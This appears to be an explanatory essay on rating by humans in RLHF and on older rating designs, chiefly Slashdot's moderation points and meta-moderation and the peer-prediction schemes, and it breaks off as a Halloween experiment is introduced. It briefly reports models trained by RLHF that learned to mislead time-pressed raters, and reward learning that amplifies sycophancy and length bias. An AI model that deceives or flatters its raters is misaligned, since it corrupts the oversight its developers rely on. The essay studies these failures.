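# Rationing and rotating authority among human raters of AI

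## How human ratings steer AI, and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. A person reads two answers a chatbot gave to the same question and records which one is better. Thousands of these records then shape how the chatbot answers everybody else. AI companies call the people who do this work annotators, labelers or contractors. Web forum moderators, university graders and scientific journal reviewers do similar work. All of them are raters, people who judge items, and all of them can make mistakes, get tired or have a stake in the result.

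Web forums, university courses, environmental regulators and scientific conferences depended on raters whom nobody could fully check long before AI developers did. Some of them limited how much one rater could decide, rotated the job among people, had some raters check others, or paid raters according to how their reports compared with their peers' reports. Whether such designs could help with AI depends on how ratings affect an AI system and what goes wrong with them.

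### From a label to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the simplest version of RLHF into four steps. First, raters compare possible answers by some criterion, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Each record of which of two answers a rater judged better is a preference label. Second, if several raters judged the same answers, the developer combines their labels, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the labels to train a separate model, the reward model, which can score any answer, including ones no human has read. Fourth, the chatbot produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

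The reward model usually rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, sets out. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores predict that raters will split evenly, and a one-point lead for A predicts that 73% will choose it. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the labels as closely as possible, so the scores reflect the raters' bad habits as well as their good judgment. When training the chatbot on these scores, developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot, because without one it tends to produce degenerate answers that exploit errors in the scores. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the labels,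 so it depends on them just as much. Developers now also take many labels from other AI models, which is cheaper but raises the same question of whether those models judge well.

The kind of human judgment used to train a model can also help determine whether it is released and shape its reputation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in-house experts who spend time with each candidate model before release, and small trials in which users click thumbs up or thumbs down. Public leaderboards rank rival companies' models by visitors' votes.

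### What many weak raters can and cannot do

Raters of AI are often weak, which can mean two things. A rater may be right only somewhat more often than chance, or may be competent but unable to check the answer fully because it is too long or too technical for the time available.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how bad the second situation can get. They gave readers three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long passage, and programming students ten minutes to judge a piece of code. RLHF barely made the models more correct, but it made the raters worse at judging them. On code, the raters' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On the reading questions, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general reward model, and from 42.9% to 58.5% with one built for the task. Each reading question had only two possible answers, so 58.5%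 is worse than guessing. The models were small by today's standards, and the researchers chose the time limits.

The case for using many weak raters goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states that the theorem assumes each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. If both assumptions hold, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches 100%.

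If raters each pick the better of two answers 60% of the time, a majority of nine is right 73% of the time, a majority of 25 is right 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Larger groups do better, even though each rater is no more accurate, because raters err on different comparisons and the majority usually outvotes those who are wrong.

Adding raters helps less when they tend to make mistakes on the same questions, even if each rater is still right 60% of the time on average. Suppose four questions in five are straightforward, and each rater gets those right 70% of the time. On the fifth, the wrong answer is long, fluent or flattering, and each rater is right only 20% of the time. (The average is still 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%.) A majority of nine is now right 72% of the time, a majority of 25 is right 79% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 80% of the time. Accuracy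 stays at 80% however many more raters the developer hires, because a bigger panel is even more likely to choose the wrong answer on the misleading questions. With nine raters, the result is close to the 73% they would reach if their mistakes were independent, so the problem becomes noticeable only when the developer adds raters to improve accuracy.

Raters who never meet can still make the same error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat as possible causes.

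Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss for panels of AI judges. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine language models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time; independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Cleverer ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, raised the panel to 32 models and, on the same kind of measure, still got about two votes.

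Human panels seem to do better, though not as well as their headcount suggests. Kohli estimates that ten labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. He drew the labels at random from a large pool of crowd answers, so the estimate could easily be too high for a working labelling team whose members share an office and a supervisor.

Human raters share some habits. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects findings from several labelling projects in which raters slightly favoured longer answers, a preference that RLHF then greatly amplifies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) models another habit, rewarding answers that endorse the view in the user's question over answers that are true. The paper conjectures that this bias grows when the person who wrote the question also labels the answers.

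In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, adding a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks along with several other changes, and the model became noticeably sycophantic. In pre-release testing, a few expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the larger group of trial users liked it and missed the problem. OpenAI went with the users, launched the update, and began undoing it three days later. Its early view was that the changes had caused the problem in combination, so the click signal was probably not the only cause.

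### Collusion, fatigue and capture

Raters can share an error in good faith. Three other failures have more to do with the rater's situation. Collusion is when raters coordinate their reports to change a result or collect pay. Capture is when a rater comes to serve the party being judged, or whoever selects or pays the rater. Fatigue is a decline or drift in judgment caused by workload or exposure to unpleasant material.

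All three failures are easy to confuse with honest disagreement, which is not a failure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a detailed answer and another who finds it too wordy. Both labels are accurate, so a developer who removes one of them to clean the data loses information about users.

Colluding raters can sometimes be detected because they agree with each other more than the items they rate can explain. Raters may misreport their preferences for reasons other than money. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters can act strategically once they understand how the developer combines labels. Standard reward models in effect use something close to a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. Under such a rule, a voter can help a favorite by ranking a strong rival lower than they honestly would.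 *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that most work on learning from diverse preferences assumes truthful labels. These are arguments about incentives, and a rater acting alone is not colluding, but raters who share an incentive have an obvious reason to coordinate.

Capture is harder to see in the labels, since a captured rater may be consistent, careful and confident. Comparing the same rater's judgments when different people are paying is more revealing, because an honest opinion should stay the same whoever pays.

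Measuring the effect of fatigue means comparing the same rater's judgments at different hours. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) sets out when that effect matters. If strain pushes raters in random directions, it acts like noise and averaging removes it. If it pushes many of them the same way for a long time, say toward quick and emotionally soothing answers, averaging does not remove the bias and the reward model learns it. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, and notes that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from preference ranking. Outside researchers would have difficulty testing it because the available datasets usually leave out time on task, breaks and workload, and do not reliably identify the rater.

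Some disagreement among raters also doesn't reflect real opinions. People asked about something they have never considered will often make up an answer on the spot. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Deciding whose disagreement reflects a real opinion can therefore change what the AI learns from those prompts.

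Five designs recur among institutions that have tried to contain these failures.

- Rationing caps how many ratings, or how much weight, one rater has in a period, as the technology news site Slashdot did with its moderation points. It limits what a colluding group or an exhausted rater can do, and matters most where a few people would otherwise supply most of the labels.
- Rotation passes the power to rate from one set of people to another over time. It works mainly against capture, since anyone who wants a friendly rater has to keep winning over new ones, and it gives tired raters a rest.
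- Random assignment lets a lottery decide who rates which item. Colluders can no longer arrange to meet on the item they care about, and the rated party can no longer pick its judge.
- Meta-moderation has other people judge a sample of the ratings, with consequences for the raters who made them. It can catch careless, tired or captured raters, provided the checkers are not in the same condition.
- Peer prediction pays or scores a rater by how the report relates to other raters' reports, with no correct answer available. Its target is the rater who saves effort by clicking at random. Collusion is its weak point, because raters may also earn well by agreeing on an empty answer.

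None of the five, on its own, corrects an error that raters sincerely share. If a lottery replaces one rater who likes long answers with another who does too, the preference remains, and paying raters to match their peers could reward it.

### Three jobs that a rater might have

So far, we have assumed that a rating can be right or wrong. Condorcet's theorem depends on that assumption, which is doubtful for some of the questions raters are asked. Coyne argues that developers have been asking raters to do three different jobs, often without saying which.

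In the job Coyne calls extension, raters answer as the designers would if they had time. The clearest example is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they counted it against applicants for the rating job if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. If a rater in this job disagrees with the designers, the designers have good reason to overrule the label.

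Raters can instead supply evidence, which gives designers a reason to change their minds. The evidence may be about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or about what a community believes or finds offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant in this category because the company let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter the raters by agreement.

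In the remaining role, authority, a label counts because of who gave it, much as a vote does. A lone contractor lacks this authority, but Coyne thinks a group might gain it if the group is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by it.

| The rater's job | Whom to choose | Tests that fit | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Match with the designers' own labels; agreement among raters | Treat it as noise and take one verdict |
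| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement among raters | A majority verdict is defensible, on Condorcet's reasoning |
| Evidence about public views | A representative sample, or people who know the public well | Neither of the two | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither of the two | Settle it by a fair rule, with majority vote as a starting point |

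The meaning of "better aggregation" therefore depends on what the ratings are for. For extension, it means predicting the designers' judgments more accurately. For facts, it means being right more often. For public views, it means preserving the proportions, so that a 60–40 split stays 60–40. Under authority, the goal is an outcome that people can accept as fair, including those who lost, rather than a more accurate rule.

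Whether a test of conformity is appropriate also depends on the raters' role, and this directly affects the design of rating schemes. Suppose a company checks a sample of each rater's labels against its own answer key and dismisses those who stray. This is sensible quality control if the raters are meant to be an extension of the company's judgment. If they are meant to represent the public, the company has captured them. Coyne says that extension and authority cannot be mixed, because selecting raters for agreement and overriding them when they deviate destroys the independence that gave them authority. Paying raters for matching their peers creates a similar problem, since someone with a sincere minority view loses money for reporting it.

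Raters may not be able to hold any authority while the developer writes the instructions, picks the criteria and pays their wages. Coyne answers that governments set up independent agencies and then keep their distance. That shows a developer could do the same, but the examples are weak. The best known, a research method called jury learning, lets whoever builds the system choose which groups sit on the jury and in what proportion, which is quite different from a random draw.

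Many raters probably don't know whether they are being asked about company policy, the facts or public standards. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT asked raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which a conscientious person could read in any of these ways. Coyne suspects that this confusion partly explains why raters so often disagree. The proposed remedy is to split up the work. The designers would judge the chatbot's tone by their own taste, knowledgeable raters would check medication doses, a sample of the community would judge offensiveness, and a representative body with binding powers would decide whether the chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. That would cost more than a single pool of raters, and someone would still have to decide how much each group's labels count when they conflict.

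## Slashdot's moderation points and meta-moderation

Slashdot's raters have an easier job than most people who judge AI. Editors post technology news, readers argue in the comments, and volunteer readers called moderators rate those comments so that others can skip the bad ones. Moderators are unpaid and untrained, and since 1999 the site has given each of them very little authority.

### From 25 raters to almost anyone

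Rob Malda and Jeff Bates registered slashdot.org in September 1997. *The web as exception* (Stevenson, 2013) describes the comments section at that time as little more than a text file. It had no accounts, so anyone could post as "Rob Malda", and Malda had to remove abusive comments by hand. He added accounts in the summer of 1998, largely because of spam. The software could then record who posted each comment and how other people received it.

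In September 1998 Malda invited 25 regular contributors to add points to good comments and subtract them from bad ones. By March 1999 the 25 were rating less and readers were posting more, so he invited another 400. He chose people whose comments had scored well with the first 25. Later that year he opened the job to almost any regular reader.

Each time the group of moderators grew, its members got less power. *Slashdot Moderation* (CmdrTaco, 1999), a user guide by Malda, who posts as CmdrTaco, explains that 25 people are easy to keep an eye on and 400 are not. The first 25 had hundreds of points each, the 400 had dozens, and ordinary readers got five. With thousands of moderators, Malda could no longer rely on supervision, so he had to assume that some were bad and cap everyone's points to limit the harm any of them could do.

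Malda's experience with the 400 moderators supported that assumption. On 25 March 1999, days after they started, he announced changes on Slashdot and reported that he had already removed about 15 of them for abuses and violations. In his later guide, he put the figure at several dozen. These figures represent roughly 4% to 10% of a group he had picked for writing good comments. The rest rated 30% of comments at first but only 10–20% by the end of the week, which Malda attributed to the excitement wearing off.

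Some readers who replied to the announcement worried about how Malda chose raters. One warned that if only people who favoured Linux got good scores, only they would become raters, and they would then reward more people like themselves. The same reader also doubted that good writers make good raters. Malda's next set of rules addressed that doubt by letting ordinary readers qualify without writing anything brilliant, but it did less to stop raters from rewarding people like themselves.

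### Five points and three days

Under the 1999 rules, raters had to be logged in, because Malda wanted some accountability. Their accounts could not be among the newest few thousand, which stopped people from opening accounts just to get points and gave newcomers a few weeks to learn how the site worked. Raters also had to read the site about as often as the average user, which excluded both compulsive reloaders and occasional visitors. Anyone could opt out.

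The last condition was that a rater's karma could not be negative, which Malda used to weed out spam accounts. Karma is a running total based mainly on how raters have scored a person's comments, though it also rises when the editors publish a story the person sent in.

Eligible readers took turns as raters. Every 30 minutes the software counted the new comments and gave tokens to a proportionate number of these readers. Anyone who collected enough tokens became a rater and received five points. The site compares this to jury duty, since nobody knows when their turn will come and it is soon over. Lampe and Johnston report in *Follow the (Slash) dot* that about 67,000 readers were eligible in one week of September 2004, and that the software selected about 5,000 a day. If it spread the turns evenly, each reader had a turn about every 13 days.

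Each point allows one rating. The rater picks a word from a menu next to the comment, such as "Informative" or "Flamebait". A positive word raises the comment's score by one, and a negative word lowers it by one. Comments from logged-in users normally start at 1 and anonymous ones at 0, while those from users with high karma can start at 2. Readers choose a threshold and see only the comments that reach it, so raters affect how many people see a comment but never delete it.

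Raters complained that five points were too few. One suggestion was to give them unlimited points on five stories instead. A 2000 answer in Slashdot's FAQ says that a good rater could do far more that way, but a bad one could wreck all five discussions. Malda preferred a hundred unrated comments to a hundred that someone with a grudge had rated badly.

The points expire after three days so that nobody can save them for a favourite argument. Malda thought three days was, if anything, too long, and considered 24 hours. He didn't mind if points went unused, because the software would give some to another reader. Five thousand raters a day, with five points each, could make 25,000 ratings. Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, counted 293,608 ratings in two months of 2003, or about 4,800 a day. Unless rating grew enormously over the following year, about four in five points probably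 expired.

Raters also can't post in a discussion they are rating. Malda admitted this rule was controversial, but argued that enough people read without posting to do the rating. Raters who post in a discussion after rating it don't get their points back. The FAQ explains why with a character called Naughty Bob, who spends his five points pushing an agenda, waits two days until the discussion has died, posts in it, and asks for his points back because he is now a participant. If the site returned them, he could do this forever.

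Malda kept scores between −1 and 5 for two reasons. With a fixed minimum, readers can see every comment by setting their threshold to −1, and a comment that raters have treated unfairly needs only a few points to recover, however many of them disliked it.

Malda also limited karma. O'Reilly's *Moderation Configuration Variables*, part of a 2002 handbook to the site's software, gives a default range of −25 to 50. Without a maximum, a popular user could build up so much karma that bad ratings would no longer matter. Malda also replaced the number that users saw with a word, from "Terrible" to "Excellent", because people were treating karma like a video game score.

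These rules serve two aims that can conflict. O'Reilly's *Comment Moderation*, from the same handbook, explains that the system should spread power widely among users, yet tend to concentrate it in those who use it well. Five expiring points spread power, and karma concentrates it. (X's Community Notes also makes people earn some of their powers.)

The editors have unlimited points, which they used for about 3% of all ratings in 2003. Malda's reason for exempting them from rationing was that a single malicious user can flood the site with dozens of junk comments. Burying these would use up the points of several ordinary raters, while an editor can do it in seconds. Rationing suits a site with many small decisions to make but works poorly when one person creates a lot of work at once.

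### Rating the raters

A cap limits what a bad rater can do in one turn, but the same person may get another turn two weeks later, so Malda added meta-moderation in September 1999. Michael (2001) copied the instructions into *Smalltalk & Squeak featured on Slashdot*, a message to a programmers' mailing list. Under those instructions, each volunteer evaluated ten random ratings from the past few weeks, and poorly ranked raters would lose their eligibility.

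For each rating, the meta-moderator saw the comment and the word the rater had chosen, and could click to read the surrounding discussion. The meta-moderator could judge the rating only "fair" or "unfair". These verdicts counted towards the rater's karma, which affected the rater's chances of getting more points. An unfair verdict didn't correct the comment's score; another rater had to spend a point to do that.

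Raters chose which comments to rate, but the software chose which ratings a meta-moderator would check, so someone with a grudge couldn't seek out an enemy's ratings. This didn't stop people from judging everything the same way. Stevenson reports that Malda had the software ignore volunteers whose verdicts leaned too far in one direction.

In 2006 Malda tried another way of weighting people's judgments, this time for tags, the labels readers attach to stories. Any logged-in reader could add tags, but they counted for more if the reader's past tags had matched or predicted those of Malda and the editors. Stevenson calls this a kind of "pyramid scheme" with Malda at the top, designed to predict what the editors would choose. In Coyne's terms, it made readers an extension of the staff. Under meta-moderation, by contrast, other readers judged the raters.

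Meta-moderation changed in 2008. In a journal entry on Slashdot, Malda announced that plus and minus buttons would replace "fair" and "unfair", and that people would now say whether the comment was good or bad for them. For example, he marked down most jokes with the top score of 5 because he didn't find them funny. Volunteers could also judge more than ten comments a day, but each one after the tenth would count for less.

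The new buttons changed the question meta-moderators were answering. Before, a meta-moderator who thought a joke was feeble could still accept "Funny" as a fair rating, but now the same person would press minus. In the SourceForge bug report *Change in metamoderation feels confusing* (2008), one user complained that the new task felt more like moderation than meta-moderation. The user had at first pressed the buttons to agree or disagree with the rating, as before. If others did the same, the site was adding together answers to two different questions.

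It isn't clear which question Slashdot asks meta-moderators today. In mid-2026 its help page *Moderation and Metamoderation* still told volunteers that they were rating the ratings and should mark acceptable ones "Fair". Either the site went back to the old question or nobody updated the page. The rest of the design is still recognisable. The page compares rating to jury duty and says meta-moderation is open to the oldest 92.5% of accounts. Another current page, *Karma, Thresholds, Abuse, etc*, confirms that karma determines who gets to rate, that meta-moderation can change karma, and that editors have unlimited points.

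### Two months of logs

The best evidence on how the system worked comes from Lampe and Resnick, who analysed Slashdot's logs from 31 May to 30 July 2003 and interviewed three editors. At that time, meta-moderators still judged ratings "fair" or "unfair". The logs covered 489,948 comments, 293,608 ratings and 1,576,937 meta-moderations, or more than five meta-moderations per rating.

Rationing spread the work. In those two months 24,069 people rated comments, and half of them made seven ratings or fewer. The busiest rater outside the staff made 164, about one in every 1,800 ratings. Nearly 8,000 of the raters posted no comments, which supports Malda's claim that silent readers could do much of the job. Nobody measured fatigue, but making seven ratings in two months is unlikely to have tired anyone.

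Meta-moderators agreed with the ratings 92% of the time, accepting 94% of positive ratings but only 77% of negative ones. Just 453 raters, about 2% of the total, had more than half the verdicts go against them. A typical rater with seven ratings would have received nearly 40 verdicts. That is enough to identify a persistent offender, although several verdicts on the same rating reveal less about a rater than the same number on different ratings.

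Correcting bad ratings went less well. Lampe and Resnick looked at ratings that at least two-thirds of meta-moderators had called unfair. Another rater had moved the comment's score back in the other direction after 34% of the unfair positive ratings and 40% of the unfair negative ones. (The paper's abstract rounds this up to "about half".) Meta-moderation could penalise a rater for an unfair rating without correcting the comment's score.

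The process was also slow compared with the conversation. Half of a typical story's comments arrived within 174 minutes, but more than 40% of the comments that reached a score of 4 took longer than that to get there. Raters pushed bad comments down faster. Half of the comments they lowered to 0 or −1 got there within 28 minutes.

### What the lottery left to choice

Only 28% of comments received any rating, and which ones did depended heavily on where and when people posted them.

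| Comment | Share that received a rating | Median wait for the first rating |
|---|---|---|
| In the first fifth of the discussion | 59% | 22 minutes |
| In the middle | 25% | 79 minutes |
| In the last fifth | 7% | 288 minutes |
| Starts a new thread | 48% | 46 minutes |
| Replies to another comment | 22% | 120 minutes |
| Starting score 2 | 30% | 108 minutes |
| Starting score 1 | 29% | 86 minutes |
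| Starting score 0 | 25% | 45 minutes |
| Starting score −1 | 9% | 37 minutes |

Slashdot's design explains much of this. The software selected the raters, who then chose which comments to rate and could read the site with the same thresholds as everyone else. By default, comments that started a thread were visible from a score of 1, while replies needed a score of 4. An excellent anonymous reply posted six hours into a discussion would start at 0, so raters who kept the default view would never see it, and most of the others would already have moved on to newer stories. To become visible by default, it would need four points from raters who deliberately looked through the hidden comments.

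Late replies may just be worse, so Lampe and Resnick controlled for comment length, the author's karma and whether the author was anonymous. The differences remained. Because those are crude measures of quality, Lampe and Resnick ran two more tests.

They first compared how long comments waited for a rating, reasoning that among comments that got one, the wait should reflect attention and not quality. That is debatable, since a brilliant comment might be noticed sooner. Late comments and replies did wait longer. The paper contradicts itself on starting scores. According to its text, comments with higher starting scores got their first rating sooner, but the medians in the table above show that they waited longer.

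The other test is more convincing. It covered only negative ratings that meta-moderators had judged unfair. Someone corrected the mistake 57% of the time when the comment stood at 4, but only 25% of the time when it stood at −1, where the mistake had done most to hide the comment. Since all of these ratings had been judged wrong, it's hard to attribute the difference to the quality of the comments.

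Raters might also have been following one another. Someone who sees a comment at −1 may assume that earlier raters had good reason and leave it alone. Lampe and Resnick could not separate this from inattention because they didn't know which comments each rater had read. The site can point raters to neglected comments if they are overlooking them, but it has to hide the current scores if raters are copying earlier verdicts.

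Lampe and Resnick concluded that a system like Slashdot's has four goals that conflict:

- It should rate comments quickly.
- It should rate them accurately, by the community's standards.
- It should give each rater little influence over any one comment.
- It should ask little of raters, so that they keep taking part.

A comment needed between two and five positive ratings to reach a score of 4, depending on its starting score. Giving early raters more weight would have raised good comments to that score sooner, but it would also have given those raters more power and produced more mistakes for others to fix. Letting people rate whatever they were reading kept the work light but left some comments neglected.

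They proposed a special view of the discussion for raters, which would show new and recently rated comments even if their scores were low. Once enough raters had seen a comment and left it alone, the software would treat its score as settled. This would make a lack of ratings more informative than it was on Slashdot, where a comment might have gone unrated because its score was already right or because nobody had read it.

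The site could also have assigned comments to raters at random, as some regulators and conferences do when they assign auditors and reviewers. Several of Malda's rules exist only because raters choose which comments to rate. Without that choice, they would have little reason to hoard points for a favourite argument. But most comments are neither very good nor very bad, and volunteers might soon tire of reading whatever the software gave them. Malda's raters worked for free partly because rating hardly interrupted their reading.

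Free choice also leaves room for collusion, which Lampe and Resnick did not measure. About 5,000 of 67,000 eligible readers were selected each day and their points lasted three days, so up to 22% could have had points at any moment. A group of 20 eligible friends could expect about four of them to have points, enough to raise a comment from 1 to 5. The limit of five points each therefore restricts a small group that agrees on a target much less than it restricts someone acting alone, especially as nearly half of all rated comments received only one rating. Meta-moderation might catch the group afterwards if the comment was bad enough for strangers to call the ratings unfair.

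### What 92% agreement means

Lampe and Resnick took the 92% agreement rate as a sign that Slashdot's users broadly agreed on what makes a good comment. The rate doesn't establish how accurate the ratings were, because the meta-moderators had no answer key and saw each rating before judging it.

Seeing the original rating probably raised the agreement rate, since it's easier to accept someone else's verdict as fair than to reach the same verdict alone. The site also encourages generosity. Its current help page tells meta-moderators who would have chosen "Informative" instead of "Insightful" to mark the rating "Fair" and move on. A volunteer who clicked "fair" ten times without reading would also have counted as agreeing ten times. Lampe and Resnick had only the logs, so they couldn't tell how common this was. Finding out would have required inserting some deliberately bad ratings or asking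 people to score comments without seeing the earlier verdict.

Still, meta-moderators accepted negative ratings less readily than positive ones, which suggests that not all of them were clicking without considering the ratings. The more meta-moderators objected to a rating, the more likely a later rater was to reverse it. So the verdicts contained some information, even if 92% overstates how often two people would have agreed independently.

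The raters had also picked the easy cases. They spent points only on comments they thought deserved a different score, and left 72% of comments alone. In his guide, Malda puts most comments in the "average" category and says they need the most attention from raters. Agreement about obvious insults doesn't show whether raters would agree about these average comments.

Shared taste probably accounts for much of the rest. Malda picked the first 25 raters, and the next 400 were chosen based on the scores those raters gave. After that, eligibility still depended on karma awarded by raters, so people the existing raters disliked were less likely to get a turn. One reader feared in 1999 that Apple and BSD users' views would be pushed even further down, and agreement among the remaining raters can't show whether that happened.

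The editors' ratings give a rough baseline for everyone else's. According to the FAQ, meta-moderators in 2003 accepted 94.7% of the editors' positive ratings and 95.1% of everyone else's. Even the editors, who set the site's standards, stayed below 95%, so the remaining 5% probably reflects differences of opinion or careless checking more than bad raters. The editors did somewhat better on negative ratings, at 83.6% against 79.1%, perhaps because they spent much of their time removing obvious junk.

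Shared taste was good enough for much of what Slashdot wanted, because other readers' approval is decent evidence of what readers will like. "Informative" is different because it implies that the comment is right. The FAQ includes a complaint that early comments get points for sounding confident, and that better-informed ones come too late. Malda answered that raters should check links and skip comments they couldn't judge. A meta-moderator who knew no more than the rater would have called the points for confident-sounding comments fair.

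The penalties may also have discouraged honest criticism. Meta-moderators rejected 23% of negative ratings but only 6% of positive ones, so raters could better protect their karma by rating comments positively. Raters made 79% of their ratings positive, but Slashdot also asked them in its official guidelines to concentrate on promoting good comments, and the logs don't show how much each influence contributed.

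### Newcomers, politics and a smaller site

Lampe and Johnston surveyed 233 people who had opened Slashdot accounts in late 2004. On average, these newcomers rated their ability to write a comment that raters would score highly at 3.66 out of 5. Their confidence had almost no relation to the scores they later received (a correlation of 0.14, which could easily be chance). Perhaps people on Slashdot disagreed about good comments more than they realised, or perhaps some newcomers were trying to annoy everyone. Only 8% of those invited took part, so the survey is weak evidence about newcomers in general.

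The same study followed 11,079 new accounts through the logs and found that newcomers whose first comment got no rating were less likely to post again than those whose comment was rated up or down. Unrated newcomers who did post again took a median of 9.8 hours, compared with 4.2 hours after a positive rating and 50 minutes after a negative one. But once Lampe and Johnston accounted for how much people read the site, a rating no longer clearly predicted whether they would post again. People who read more may have been more likely to return whether or not they were rated.

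Lampe, Zube and colleagues (2014), in *Crowdsourcing civility*, found that Slashdot's users increasingly agreed about which comments deserved a rating, and which rating. They also found that people posted and rated differently in the site's political forum than in the rest of the site, and concluded that this kind of moderation can keep large, lively debates civil. The growing agreement might mean that people learned the site's standards, or that those who disagreed with the standards gave up and left.

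The design depended partly on Slashdot's size. *Barrapunto vs. Slashdot* (Navarro and Simon, 2008) compares Slashdot with its much smaller Spanish sister site, Barrapunto, which had 34,070 users. Roughly 2% of users rated comments on each site, but they covered only 18% of comments on Barrapunto, against 28% on Slashdot. Slashdot's raters also gave more ratings on average, 13 each against 8.8. Navarro and Simon describe Barrapunto's raters as more active because they compare Barrapunto's average with Slashdot's median, which was 7.

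On Barrapunto, the smaller site, only 8% of those who wrote comments also checked ratings through meta-moderation, compared with 31% on Slashdot. Malda had relied on silent readers to rate discussions they weren't part of, but Barrapunto had hardly any. During the two months of the study, 32% of Slashdot's raters posted nothing, compared with 3% of Barrapunto's, so nearly everyone who handed out points on Barrapunto had also posted comments that could receive them.

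## An experiment that paid people by comparing their reports

Slashdot's meta-moderators judged other people's ratings but had little reason to do so carefully. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser object that when people check ratings, someone has to motivate the checkers too, and that the checkers could have spent their effort rating more comments. They propose peer prediction instead, which needs no checkers because it pays raters by comparing their reports. (Resnick also co-wrote the study of Slashdot's logs.)

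### Why paying for agreement fails

The obvious scheme, paying two raters whenever their reports match, can reward false reports. Miller and colleagues give an example in which half of all products are good and half are poor. A good product pleases 85% of its buyers, and a poor one pleases 45%. A disappointed buyer will think less of the product, but should still put the chance that the next buyer is pleased at 54%. If the site pays for agreement, the disappointed buyer can expect to earn more by claiming to be pleased.

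Paying for agreement also discourages expertise. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) discusses a computer game in which two strangers score points by giving an image the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx has a better chance of scoring by typing "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

### Making honesty the best reply

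Peer prediction relies on a buyer's own experience being evidence about other people's. A disappointed buyer thinks the next buyer has a 54% chance of being pleased, while a pleased buyer thinks the chance is 71%. The site turns each report into the corresponding forecast and scores it against another buyer's report. The scoring formula has to give people their best average score when the forecast matches what they believe. One such formula is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other buyer's report.

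With this formula, the disappointed buyer expects −0.69 points for an honest report and −0.75 for claiming to be pleased. (The site can add a constant to make the payments positive.) Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rater can expect to gain by lying, provided the other raters are honest.

The site can multiply all the payments to cover the effort of rating or to outweigh a bribe, but this can get expensive. In the example, an honest report earns about 0.07 points more on average than a lie, so each point would have to be worth about $15 to outweigh a $1 bribe. A buyer who reported being pleased would then see their pay vary by about $13 depending on what one other buyer said. Miller and colleagues suggest averaging over several peers to reduce the role of luck.

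The site also has to know how common good products are and how often good and bad products please people, and raters have to share those beliefs. Extra knowledge about peers can give raters a reason to misreport. For example, an economist on a mixed review panel who can guess what the computer scientists will like may earn more by reporting that instead of their own opinion.

Miller and colleagues knew that raters might collude. They suggested choosing each rater's peer at random after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns, and sometimes bringing in an outside expert. They also designed a version in which raters fund one another's payments, so that they can't all profit from colluding.

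Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, works without the operator knowing what raters believe beforehand. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer's score is

log(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose everyone predicts that 20% will admit to exaggerating their tax deductions, and 30% do. "Yes" scores log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and "no" scores log(0.70/0.80) = −0.13, so the minority answer wins. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain why this rewards honesty. People who exaggerate their deductions tend to think the habit is more common than other people do, so they expect the group to underestimate it. That makes "yes" the answer they expect to be surprisingly common, and honest taxpayers expect the same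 of "no". A separate score rewards accurate predictions. The method needs a large group, and honesty is again only one of its equilibria. It has recently found a use in training language models, in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026).

### Trick or treat

Both schemes also have uninformative equilibria, stable patterns in which raters earn well by matching one another but reveal nothing about the items. Miller and colleagues thought people would probably settle on honest reports anyway, because they have scruples and few chances to communicate. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Trick or Treat* with a game about Halloween.

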